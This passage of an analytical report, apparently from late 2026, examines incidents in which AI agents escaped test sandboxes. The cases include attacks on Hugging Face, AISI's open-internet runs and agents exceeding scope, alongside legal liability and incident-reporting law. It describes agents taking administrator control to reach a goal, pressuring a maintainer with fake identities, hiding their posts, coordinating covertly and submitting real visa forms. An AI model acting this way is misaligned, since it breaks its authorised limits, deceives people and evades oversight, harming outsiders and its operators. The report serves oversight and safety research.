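| AISI's supply-chain simulation | Completed attacks outside the scope | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident | Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Flags for more serious misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol: the baseline | GPT-6 Astra: about half as many |
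| Anthropic's exercise with no solution inside its scope | Severely harmful actions | Claude Mythos 5: about 80% | Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

OpenAI cites the 0 percent result in calling Astra its most aligned model. It specifies that Sol ran without production safeguards, but doesn't make clear whether Astra did too. If Astra ran with them, the comparison changed both the model and the safeguards. A developer's new model is also likely to do well on a test based on an incident the developer has just spent weeks studying. AISI's simulation presented a different temptation, so it is a better check of whether the improvement carries over to new situations.

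Both results can still be correct. Astra was equally skilled in the two tests, so skill can't explain why it behaved worse than Sol in one and better in the other. The contrast supports treating capability and propensity as separate causes. It also means nobody can rank the two models by propensity without specifying the setting.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have noticed signs that the environment wasn't real. OpenAI attaches a similar caveat to its own alignment tests. A model that suspects a test might behave well to pass it, or might be more willing to attack because nobody would be hurt. In Anthropic's replica, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

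### Tasks that nobody had solved

ExploitGym contains an accidental experiment on the effect of the task. OpenAI found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks were ones no model had ever answered correctly. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

If agents discussed D tasks in all, 0.93 × D of them came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07 × D from the other 700. An unsolved task was therefore

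(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up. Since there are only 198 unsolved tasks, agents can't have discussed more than about 213 tasks altogether, which leaves at most 15 of the 700 that some model had solved.

The agents did not choose their tasks, and they shared the same models and network, so the task is the most likely explanation for the difference. Part of its effect may come from time, because an agent that can't solve its task has longer to come across the board than one that submits an answer and finishes. Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may also be very hard rather than "impossible", the word Wijk and colleagues use for a task whose assigned flaw cannot be exploited at all.

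Dropping the impossible tasks would have been an easy precaution, and it might have prevented the July board, since the agent that started the board had been given one. It would not be a lasting solution, because a capability test needs tasks at the limit of what models can do, and nobody knows exactly where that limit is beforehand.

OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers get, and agents with larger budgets were also more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board. Because OpenAI set the budgets, this is closer to a designed experiment than the comparison of tasks is. But longer runs also give agents more opportunities to do these things. An agent with a steady 1 percent chance of joining in any hour has about a 10 percent chance over 10 hours and a 33 percent chance over 40, without becoming any more inclined to join. Telling whether long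 reasoning changes a model's behavior would require a rate per hour or per thousand steps.

OpenAI also searched the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the main research model, and found that agents probed infrastructure outside the task more often as training went on. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post display a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time. It was rewarded for this. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent throughout the run, but serious ones, such as those passing data between agents, became much more frequent.

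This trend is consistent with faulty rewards teaching the model to break out of its limits, but a model also becomes more skilled during training. An early version may have been just as inclined to seek the same access but lacked the skill to get it. Training a second copy without the faulty rewards would show how much they contributed. In Mythos 5, however, the biased reasoning Anthropic observed did not become more common over the training runs, which suggests that the rewards had not directly encouraged it.

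### 122 runs on the open internet

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. The developers' classifiers were off, and every run had open internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

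In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm.

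Willison thinks open internet access and disabled classifiers make the attacks "entirely unsurprising". They were certainly necessary for what happened, since an agent without a connection can't write to a stranger. But 112 of the 122 runs had the same connection and disabled classifiers, and involved no such action. Factors that were constant across all the runs can't explain why one model behaved so differently from the others. The runs also can't show how much a narrower connection or a working classifier would have helped, because AISI never varied either.

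In some runs, an error made the task appear impossible to the agent within its scope, which resembles the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the misbehavior did not depend on the task appearing impossible. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI says instructions about internet use had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

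The difference in percentages between Mythos 5 and Sol is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort, so the nine runs may reflect one bad decision that several other agents built on. OpenAI's 700 attacking agents likewise should not be counted as 700 separate decisions.

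Sol's record shows how much the choice of measure matters. It went out of scope in 48 percent of cases in OpenAI's test, completed an attack in 6.3 percent of AISI's simulations and took unsanctioned action in 3 percent of these runs. AISI had also found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. Sol's rate was 12.6 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The four rates count different acts in different settings, so none of them can be treated as the model's overall propensity for such acts.

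### The missing experiment

All these studies vary the model or its surroundings, but none varies both systematically. A crossed experiment would test each of several models at each of several levels of containment. In some runs, the experimenters would tell the model that it may break out, to measure how well it can get past each barrier. The other runs would show how often it tries unasked.

An invented example shows why both parts are needed. Model A is skilled but restrained, while model B is less skilled but tries far more often.

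| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a breakout unasked | 5% | 50% |
| Succeeds against a weak barrier when told to try | 80% | 60% |
| Succeeds against a strong barrier when told to try | 20% | 0% |
| Unasked breaches, weak barrier | 4% | 30% |
| Unasked breaches, strong barrier | 1% | 0% |

Model B would appear more dangerous than A if an experimenter used only the weak barrier, but less dangerous with only the strong one. Strengthening the barrier removes all of B's breaches but leaves a quarter of A's. An experimenter needs the full table to see that B requires better training or a better barrier, while A's remaining risk comes from its skill. The table would also supply the probabilities needed for a Shapley calculation.

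The experiment is affordable. Testing three models at four levels of containment, on solvable and unsolvable tasks, with and without permission, makes 48 combinations. Fifty runs of each would total 2,400. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the experiment would cost about $400,000, roughly the value of the model access that Wijk and colleagues used to analyse the July transcripts. Fifty runs per combination would be too few to detect rare behaviour, though, because zero breaches would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 6 percent. Each agent would also need its own isolated copy of the network, so that one agent's notes could not influence the next.

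AISI plans a small step in this direction. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and will start agents both outside and inside the network, according to Mathur. That will show how a model's success depends on where it starts, but it will show little about what a model would do unasked, because the models are told to attack.

A safe version of the experiment has to use a simulated internet, so it can't rule out that models behave differently when they suspect a simulation. It also needs the research model behind most of the July attack, and OpenAI has moved the saved versions of that model into restricted storage. Unless OpenAI runs it again on a properly sealed network, or lets someone else do so, an experiment can show how similar models respond to better containment, but not how the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have responded.

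## Who investigates and who is legally responsible

Even a full set of experiments on the model and its containment could not settle who is legally responsible for an intrusion, because a court also needs to know what people intended, what they should have expected, and whether the law covers the harm. A jury convicted Robert Morris even though he did not intend his worm to bring machines to a standstill.

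### United States v. Morris

The law at the time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the loss as well as the access. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reading in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

The judges compared two versions of the statute. In 1984 Congress put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 it changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access. Congress wanted to protect people who open someone else's files by accident, and a person who breaks in on purpose doesn't need that protection, even if he doesn't intend the damage. Morris's mistake about how fast the worm would copy itself was therefore no defence. He was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service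 and a fine of $10,050. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authority, because he had accounts on some of the connected computers and could lawfully send mail to others. The court answered that he had used holes in the mail and finger programs to get in, which was unrelated to their intended function. The same reasoning would probably apply to the dataset that OpenAI's agents built to make Hugging Face's server expose its settings, because Hugging Face lets people upload datasets, but not to extract its credentials.

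### When no person intended the access

Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, but nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents' instructions limited them to an assigned vulnerability. Computer-misuse law fits such a case badly. The Senate report that the Morris court relied on said that Congress did not mean to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The law professor Orin Kerr noted in the New York University Law Review in 2003 that most unauthorised-access statutes require the intruder to know both that he is accessing a computer and that he lacks authorisation.

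Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was off limits, which would be damning evidence if a person had written it. But no court can convict a language model, and a company's knowledge normally means what its employees know. In law, an "agent" is also a person who acts for someone else, but the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs therefore doesn't apply directly to software, including AI agents.

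Prosecutors could instead try to show that OpenAI's staff deliberately avoided learning what they strongly suspected. The warnings of June and early July are weak evidence for this, because they concerned a package server that OpenAI ran itself. The agents' use of Hugging Face credentials in May is more relevant, but nothing public shows that staff knew about it at the time.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST relies on a California statute against anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's to be accessed. It also cites a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars companies that developed or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused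 the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The new law removes one defense, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. The law also still lets companies dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault. LASST may also have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue, since the computers belonged to Hugging Face.

### Negligence

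A negligence claim does not require intent. The person suing must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owe reasonable care to those it endangers.

Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

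B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that running hacking tests without the package server would have cost OpenAI $200,000 in delays, and that a break-in would cost its victim $2 million. If staff had good reason to put the chance of a break-in at 2 percent, the expected loss is $40,000 and the formula doesn't demand the precaution. If earlier escapes should have led them to expect a 30 percent chance, the expected loss is $600,000 and it does. These numbers are invented, but they show why earlier incidents can turn an acceptable risk into a negligent one.

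Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if a developer argues that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. The developer doesn't have to foresee the exact flaw an agent will use. California takes this position in its own suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states both that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The two claims are compatible because a developer can foresee that an unpredictable model may cause a certain kind of harm without being able to predict when or how.

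A defendant can also point to an intervening cause, a later act by someone else that breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. This defence fails if the later act is the hazard the defendant should have guarded against. A sandbox exists to keep an agent contained, so a developer could hardly call the agent's escape an intervening cause. The developer has a better argument when strangers misuse its model, as GTG-1002 did with Claude, because they chose to commit a crime. Even then, a court could find that the developer should have expected such misuse and guarded against it.

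Juries in many US states divide fault by percentage among people and organisations, but not AI models. Separating the model's contribution to an incident from that of operations therefore matters less for OpenAI, which was responsible for both, than for Anthropic and Irregular, which built Anthropic's tests. If a victim sued both Anthropic and Irregular, each would have a reason to emphasise the other's part. The same would apply to a developer and a business that gives the developer's agent too many permissions.

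The largest obstacle for victims may be that courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, whether or not AI is involved. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a leaking gas storage facility could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. Much of the harm from an intrusion is also financial, such as the cost of paying investigators and replacing passwords.

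### How disclosed incidents change what developers should expect

Published incidents put the whole industry on notice, whereas a company's private records count only against that company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes. OpenAI had contributed models and information to METR's study. Since July, a developer that accidentally connects a hacking test to the internet can no longer plausibly claim that it couldn't have imagined the result.

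In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices call for controls designed on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. Voluntary guidance doesn't bind a court, but a claimant can offer it as evidence of what a careful company would do.

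OpenAI has said that California is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may support a complaint about selective enforcement, but it weakens any argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the problem. Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

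### Product and strict liability

Product liability concerns defects in what a company sells or distributes. To decide whether a design is defective, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk. Product liability fits the Hugging Face intrusion poorly, since OpenAI never put the main research model on the market. It would fit better if a customer's agent broke into another company. OpenAI's finding that a production harness can cut attacks more than a hundredfold might then help a claimant show that a safer design existed.

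US courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims about the design of a chatbot app go forward on the basis that the app was a product. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the state's suit over ChatGPT, which is unrelated to the hack, includes two product-liability counts. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

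Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been negligent himself. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The activity must be uncommon and carry a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

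Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued for treating the development of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. They would have to pay even for harm that no known precaution could prevent, which would discourage them from taking such risks. The main objection comes from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a chemical leak from a railway car. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was sufficient.

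Some security specialists say the labs involved in the July incidents skipped basic precautions. Under Posner's reasoning, that supports a negligence claim and weakens the case for strict liability. Helen Toner's claim that the best scientists don't know how to prevent such incidents would, if a court accepted it, do the opposite. A developer that defends itself against a negligence claim by arguing that its system was unpredictable may therefore strengthen the case for strict liability, though the requirement of physical harm would still exclude most intrusions.

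| Legal basis | If the model was unpredictably capable | If the controls were weak |
|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse | Helps the developer, since nobody intended the access | Makes little difference unless staff knew about the access |
| Negligence | Helps until there are warnings | Hurts the developer |
| Product liability for a design defect | Helps if the risk was unforeseeable at the time of sale | Hurts if the developer supplied the controls, and may help if the customer removed them |
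| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | Hurts, because care would not have been enough | Helps, because care would have been enough |

### Official action up to December 2026

Officials have mostly used consumer-protection law, which lets them act against a company for misleading the public or treating it unfairly without having to show who intended the intrusion.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August to find out whether it had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. He wants its safety protocols, records of model behaviour and an account of the damage, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. Alabama had already joined 14 other states in telling OpenAI to preserve its evidence. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026) reports that the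 states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of tests that led to the attack until it could show they were safe to run.

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, confirmed an investigation at the end of that month and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards. The marketing materials matter because a company can break consumer law by promising more safety than it provides, whatever caused the intrusion.

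California's suit goes furthest, accusing OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The state wants a court to change how OpenAI works, take profits from the alleged conduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects the "rogue AI" account and blames a company culture that he says puts growth ahead of safety.

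According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents. The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after strengthening its controls, OpenAI detected an escape within minutes but let the run continue for about two more hours. If California proves this, it may be more damaging than the July attack, because OpenAI could no longer have called such an escape unexpected. No court has yet tested these allegations.

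The White House has concentrated on reporting and audits. Its Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Officials are still designing the process. Under a separate voluntary accord, leading companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). An auditor who checks a company's controls may not be equipped to find out why an agent attacked a particular target.

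### What reporting laws require

California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will require similar reports starting in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply.

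| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | A similar short description | The harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the response, and related patterns such as near misses |
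| Root-cause analysis | No | No | Yes, by the company |
| Independent investigation | No | No | No |

The EU code requires a company's root-cause analysis to describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including inputs and failed safeguards. That covers much of what an investigator needs, but the company investigates itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research organisation, notes that developers don't have to routinely share the lessons with one another.

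The American thresholds are high. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Californian officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify, according to GovAI, but OpenAI did notify the EU of it.

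NIST's voluntary practices set a lower threshold. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, and they add a category for near misses. These definitions could cover a case that Anthropic disclosed in October and Hoefer describes. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody was hurt and the State Department said its systems were never compromised, so SB 53 would probably not require a report.

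Under the NIST definition, an action caused by a prompt injection counts as instructed because an attacker asked for it. A company may therefore need to know why its agent acted before it can classify the incident, although finding that out is one purpose of the investigation. Requiring a preliminary report before anyone has established the cause would avoid this problem.

### METR's proposal and the air-accident model

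In July 2026, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded, and whether those agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the training that produced the behaviour and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

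The Decoder lists the access that METR thinks this requires:

- running every model involved, and trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- reading complete transcripts, or using the original environments to reconstruct the incident
- interviewing staff
- running classifiers over the training data to count how often similar conduct occurred there
- ideally, training models without certain data to see whether the behaviour changes

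The outside investigators of the July attack had only some of this access. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

Air-accident investigation is the usual model for inquiries into AI incidents. Under international rules, its only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can compel companies to provide evidence. It lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts but excludes their lawyers and insurers. Courts decide liability separately, and claimants suing for damages can use the NTSB staff's factual findings but not the Board's conclusions about probable cause.

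METR's researchers have no such powers. A company can choose their questions, limit their access and decide whether to invite them back. Independence requires that someone other than the company has the final say on the questions and the report, but investigators can still use the company's help, as the NTSB does when it depends on manufacturers for expertise.

Confidentiality is the developers' most obvious objection. Training data and model weights are valuable, transcripts may contain personal information or working exploits, and rerunning a dangerous model creates a new risk of escape. These are good reasons to investigate on the company's premises and to withhold some details from the public, but weaker reasons to exclude investigators altogether. Classifiers can count examples of misconduct in training data without the data leaving the building. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing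 processes rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive evidence such as a model's written reasoning.

The incentive to keep quiet is harder to deal with. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control now appears in a lawsuit against it. A company that expects its admissions to be used this way may investigate less thoroughly or put less in writing. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) offers evidence of a similar problem with ordinary data breaches. Drawing on more than 60 interviews, it found that lawyers often told forensic firms not to write a final report or recommend improvements, for fear that claimants would obtain them.

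GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. Alongside these, it proposes mandatory reporting of near misses, data preservation rules, and independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases. The White House task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

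Too broad a safe harbour would let a careless company avoid the consequences by reporting its own mistake, and leave the victim to bear the loss. Aviation offers a more limited protection. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

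That system may be a better precedent for most AI incidents than the NTSB. An airline can't hide a crash, so crash investigators rarely depend on anyone coming forward. But an agent's escape can go unnoticed for months, as Claude Opus 4.6's did, and then the developer may be the only one who knows about it. A protected reporting scheme could get such cases reported. An intrusion that harms an outsider, as the one at Hugging Face did, could still lead to an independent investigation and a claim for damages.
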